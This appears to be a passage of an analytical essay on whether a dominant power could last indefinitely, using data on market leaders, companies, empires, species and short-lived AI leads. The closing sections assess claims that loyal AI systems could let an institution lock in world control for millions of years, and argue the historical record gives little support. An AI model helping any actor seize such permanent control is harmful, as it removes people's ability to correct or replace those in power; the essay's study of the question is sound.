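A long period without discoveries would be weak evidence of maturity, because people may not have been looking hard enough or in the right places. People used the school method of multiplication for millennia before anyone found a faster one. The evidence would be stronger if research effort rose a thousandfold and still produced nothing important.

Another sign would be that the best devices in many fields had come within a few percent of the limits that basic physics sets for any design. Even then, someone might discover new physics.

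A more direct test would compare research programmes that had no contact with each other. Suppose two programmes each make 1,000 major inventions. If 900 are the same, a method that ecologists use to count animals estimates the total number of possible inventions as 1,000 × 1,000 / 900, or about 1,111. The programmes have found 1,100 between them, so about 11 remain. If they share only 100, the estimated total is 10,000, and most have yet to be made. This method underestimates the total if some inventions are hard for both programmes to find. Two teams of copies of the same AI would be a poor test, because they would overlook the same things.

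The sign most relevant to dominance would be that new inventions no longer helped challengers. For example, rivals might receive each new invention in a realistic war game and still lose. But even if they lost with 300 inventions in a row, one invention in 1,000 could still unseat the leader, and the next important invention might not resemble the previous 300.

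## How long leaders have lasted

We can count how often past leaders lost their positions, though we can't test a leader against inventions that don't exist yet. Researchers have done this count for markets, companies, states and species. Some of their data also show whether the risk of displacement changes with age. That matters because a leader can last forever only if its risk falls fast enough that the risk added up over all time is finite.

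### Market leaders

The business historian Alfred Chandler held that market leaders tend to last, while economists influenced by Schumpeter expected them to fall quickly. Sutton (2004) objected in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate* that neither side had a benchmark. Without one, the two sides could agree that a typical leader lasts 20 years and still disagree about whether that is a long time.

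Sutton's benchmark is a random walk, in which the gap between the two largest firms moves up and down by chance. A gap that has just narrowed is as likely to widen next as to narrow further. Leads last surprisingly long in such a process even if neither firm is better, just as one player in a coin-tossing game often stays ahead for most of the game. A long reign therefore doesn't by itself show that the leader has any advantage.

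Sutton tested this on 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, such as beer, margarine and cash registers, over about 23 years from the mid-1970s. He chose Japan partly because mergers, which make it hard to say who has overtaken whom, were rare there. For each industry, he measured how much market shares normally fluctuate and simulated how often the second-largest firm would overtake the leader:

| Years from the start | Leaders overtaken, out of 45 | Average in the random walk | 95% range |
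|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2–6.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

In the first five years, leaders lost their position about as often as expected by chance. In the next ten, only two more did, compared with the 6.5 predicted. Sutton ran the test from four different starting years. Leaders tended to last longer than predicted, and in two of the four cases the results were outside the 95% range.

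A second test used the 18 industries in which the top two firms had changed places before the last two years of the data. Sutton divided the years after the change in half. In a random walk, the firms have a 50% chance of changing places again during the second half, so this should have happened in about nine industries. It happened in five, and a result that low would occur by chance about 5% of the time. In the published version of the paper, Sutton (2007) concluded that leaders in at least some industries last longer than the benchmark predicts.

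The leaders' risk of being overtaken fell over time, but it also falls in the random walk, from 2.6 expected changes in the first year to 0.4 in the fifteenth. Rivals that start close behind tend to overtake early, so the leaders that remain are mostly those with a large lead. If nothing limits the gap, the risk in a random walk eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, too slowly for any lead to be permanent.

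Every leader that fell during the twenty-three-year period lost to a rival that was already in the market at the start. The period may be too short for a newcomer to grow that large, but the result is a reason not to assume that new entrants are always the main threat.

Rapid innovation didn't always make leaders less secure. Cash registers changed from free-standing machines into computer networks linking whole companies, and market shares swung widely as one firm after another gained a technical advantage. Margarine makers also introduced new varieties quickly, but their rivals copied every success at once, so shares hardly moved. In beer, years of competition over new bottles and cans changed little. Then Asahi, the fourth-largest brewer, launched a "dry" beer. Its rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose to second place.

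Sutton doubts that anyone could have predicted these differences from observable features of the industries. He concludes that many mechanisms are at work, some protecting leaders and others undermining them, and that any average depends heavily on which industries a researcher picks.

*Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) used archival records to identify the leading brands in 125 product categories in seven different years between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leaders lost their lead within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. If the risk was constant, a leader had a 12% to 44% chance of losing its lead each decade. Leading brands of food and household supplies kept their lead longer than average, while those of clothing and durable goods lost it sooner. Leaders also kept their position more often when the economy was weak.

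Brands that lost their lead very rarely regained it. In the model with only North and South, the old leader always returns because no one else can take over. In a market with many brands, others can take over, so losing the lead is much closer to permanent than holding it.

Golder and colleagues also found that leaders lasted for substantially less time in recent eras than in earlier ones. Because this finding compares eras, it doesn't show whether older leaders are safer than younger ones. But anyone who had estimated the risk of losing the lead from the 1920s and applied it to the 2000s would have overestimated how long leaders would last.

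### Companies

A company can lead a market only while it exists, so company lifespans give a rough idea of how long a lead could last. Researchers have proposed several ways a company's risk of disappearing might change with age. A young company might be at higher risk because it lacks experience, or at lower risk while its starting capital lasts. An old one might become rigid, or so well adapted to past conditions that it can't cope with new ones.

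In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. The risk of dying was slightly lower in the first few years and about the same at every age after that. Half of the companies died within roughly ten years, whatever their industry.

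Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of "deaths", and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%, so a "death" often wasn't a failure. An acquired company may carry on under its new owner, and the purchase may make the buyer more dominant. But the risk was also roughly constant when mergers and other causes were considered separately.

British figures are similar. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 UK companies survived the 70 years after 1948. If the risk of disappearing had been the same every year, half of them would have disappeared within about 11 years.

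The curve that Daepp and colleagues fitted to their data levels off when 92.5% of companies have died. The other 7.5% are mostly companies that hadn't died yet, rather than companies that never will. When they used only the years from 1975 to 2009, the curve levelled off at 76.5%, which would make 23.5% of companies immortal, but the true share of immortal companies can't depend on how long somebody watches them.

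A constant risk can't explain the oldest companies, though. If every company had a risk of about 10% a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million would reach the age of 100, and probably none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are hundreds of years old. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578, lasted until 2006. Either some companies get safer as they age, or some are much safer from the beginning. We can't tell which from a list of the oldest companies, because it leaves out similar companies that failed.

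### Empires and states

In 2011, Samuel Arbesman studied the lifespans of about 40 ancient empires and found that their risk of ending did not change with age. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half were gone after 210 years. Their lifespans closely follow the exponential distribution that a constant risk of collapse produces. At that average, about six of the 168 should have lasted more than a millennium, and at least five did.

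The longest reigns fit less well. At that constant risk, the chance that any of the 168 would last 2,000 years is only about one in five, but the database contains two that lasted about that long, the Pandyan dynasty in southern India and Elam in what is now Iran. A few states may really be much safer than the rest, or the dates may be wrong. Kemp left Elam out of his larger database of more than 440 states, along with 29 other cases whose dates were too uncertain or which might not have been states at all. One of those 29 was Venice, which is also among Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires.

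Ciliberti also measured each empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than 300 years typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they collapsed. Longer-lived ones shrank during roughly the last fifth of their lives, but the average empire was still close to its usual size when it ended. Being large therefore gave an empire little protection from collapse.

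In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found instead that premodern states' risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that states may become more fragile because of environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity or institutions that enrich a small elite. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the pattern appeared in two databases, with 324 and 291 states.

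Part of this rise could come from missing data. A kingdom that lasted five years in the Bronze Age probably left little trace, and if databases omit many such states, young states will look safer than they were. Ciliberti's result has a weakness too, because he set the average of his exponential curve equal to the average of his data before testing the fit, which makes a good fit easier to get.

Both studies find a roughly constant risk after the first two centuries, so their disagreement matters less for permanence than it might seem. Washington State University, where one of Scheffer's co-authors works, contrasts this constant risk with human ageing. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much beyond 100. The risk for states levels off, which allows a few of them to last far longer than the rest, though not forever.

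Smaller studies have found other patterns. Kemp describes a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which would mean that their risk of ending fell with age. But according to Chi Xu, another of Scheffer's co-authors, Chinese dynasties lasted at most around 300 years, which is hard to reconcile with a power law. *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, found that in many countries the risk was high at first, then low, then high again.

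All these results also depend on what counts as an ending. Kemp's database includes both the full collapse of a society and a coup that merely replaced one dynasty with another. Between 221 BC and 1912, 22 dynasties ruled China. This history can be counted as many short reigns by different families or as one system of imperial rule that lasted more than 2,000 years with interruptions.

### Species

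The fossil record is far longer. In 1973, Van Valen used the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms to argue that extinction rates stay constant over very long intervals, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He invented the Red Queen hypothesis to explain this result. He plotted the number of survivors on a logarithmic scale against age, so that a constant risk would give a straight line. *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (Van Valen, 1979) restates the finding that, among organisms with similar ways of life, a group's risk of extinction doesn't depend on its age, although the risk differs between kinds of organisms.

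Van Valen thought the risk of extinction was constant for groups at every level, including species and the genera that contain them. Critics pointed out that if the risk is constant for species, it shouldn't be constant for genera. Suppose that, on average, a species lasts a million years and produces one new species per million years. A genus that starts with one species then has a chance of 1/(1 + t) of lasting t million years. Its chance of lasting 100 million years is one in 101, compared with about one in 10⁴³ for a single species. The genus's risk of extinction falls with age because it has had time to branch into more species.

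The genus's risk of extinction falls only as 1/t, however, so it is still certain to die out eventually. If new species appeared 10% more often than old ones died out, the genus would have a 9% chance of lasting forever. Branching could help an institution the way backup copies do, provided its branches don't become its rivals.

The fossil record also contains five mass extinctions, in which many species disappeared at about the same time. Between these, a constant extinction risk fits some well-preserved groups reasonably well. Over the last half-billion years, the overall extinction rate has declined roughly in inverse proportion to time. As with the brands, the rate changed with the date rather than with age, so old species could still have been in as much danger as young ones.

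These data measure how long species survive among competitors that keep evolving. They are only indirect evidence of how long one species could stay dominant, because a species can survive for millions of years without dominating anything.

### The AI frontier

Leads in AI have been much shorter. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in the thirteen months to early 2025. He argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for an advantage that disappears within months.

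American systems were still ahead at the end of that period, though the gap had shrunk. If it had kept shrinking at that pace, it would have closed in another four months, but *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in 2026, still assumed a lead of four to eight months. First place can also pass from one American company to another without changing the gap between countries.

Abiri's figures come from a time when AI did little AI research, so they can't show whether self-improving AI would make leads grow. The record is also far too short to tell whether a leader's risk of losing the lead changes with age.

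### From past leaders to future ones

The following table converts the findings into average risks per decade:

| What might end | Risk per decade | How the risk changes with age |
|---|---|---|
| A market leader's lead over the second-largest firm (Sutton) | 17% | Falls |
| A brand's lead (Golder and colleagues) | 12–44% | Not measured |
| A listed company (Daepp and colleagues) | About 50% | Roughly constant |
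| An empire (Ciliberti) | 3.3% | Constant |
| A premodern state (Scheffer and colleagues) | About 5% | Rises for two centuries, then constant |
| A species (Van Valen) | Depends on the kind of organism | Constant, but disputed |

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that an institution could last for millions of years. For that to happen, its risk of ending would have to be about one in a million per decade, around 30,000 times lower than it was for empires.

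They would answer that no past ruler had the means they describe, such as loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and successors. This is a good reason not to apply the historical rate directly, but the new means would have to remove almost all of the risk. Removing 99% of the risk that empires faced would make the average reign about 30,000 years.

Scheffer is sceptical of such exemptions. "We cannot expect our modern societies to be immune" to the mechanisms that ended earlier states, he told the University of Exeter, giving the example of unfairness and scarcity leading to discontent and violence. His argument is stronger for present-day states than for the institution Finnveden and his colleagues imagine, because discontent threatens rulers mainly when they need people's cooperation or can't stop them from fighting. The historical data can't show whether AI would free rulers from both problems.

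We also couldn't detect a risk as low as one in a million per decade from these data, even if it existed. Ciliberti's 168 empires add up to about 50,000 years of rule. Even if none of them had fallen, we could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 0.06% per decade, which is 600 times higher than one in a million. The records of companies and brands cover less than a century.

Estimates of how long companies or leaders last can be too high or too low, depending on which ones are counted. Very few companies in Daepp and colleagues' data died before 1975, because the database had left out many that failed early. When they counted only companies that had both appeared and died during the study, the estimated half-life fell from over ten years to seven, because this excluded the longest-lived ones. Today's leaders are a biased sample too, because a long reign is more likely than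 a short one to include any given date. If reigns last 298 years on average and the risk of one ending is constant, the reigns in progress on a given date will last 596 years on average.

A database of fallen empires also can't include a permanent one. Permanent control of the whole world by a single power could happen at most once, so we could never calculate a rate from several cases. It hasn't happened yet, which is what we would expect if it were impossible, but also if it required technology that nobody has had.

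The data are more informative about whether leaders become less likely to fall the longer they last. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" depends on rulers using each period of security to make the next one longer. Past emperors had strong reasons to try this. If they had generally succeeded, old empires would have been less likely to fall than young ones. Ciliberti found no difference, and Scheffer and colleagues found that states became more fragile during their first two centuries.
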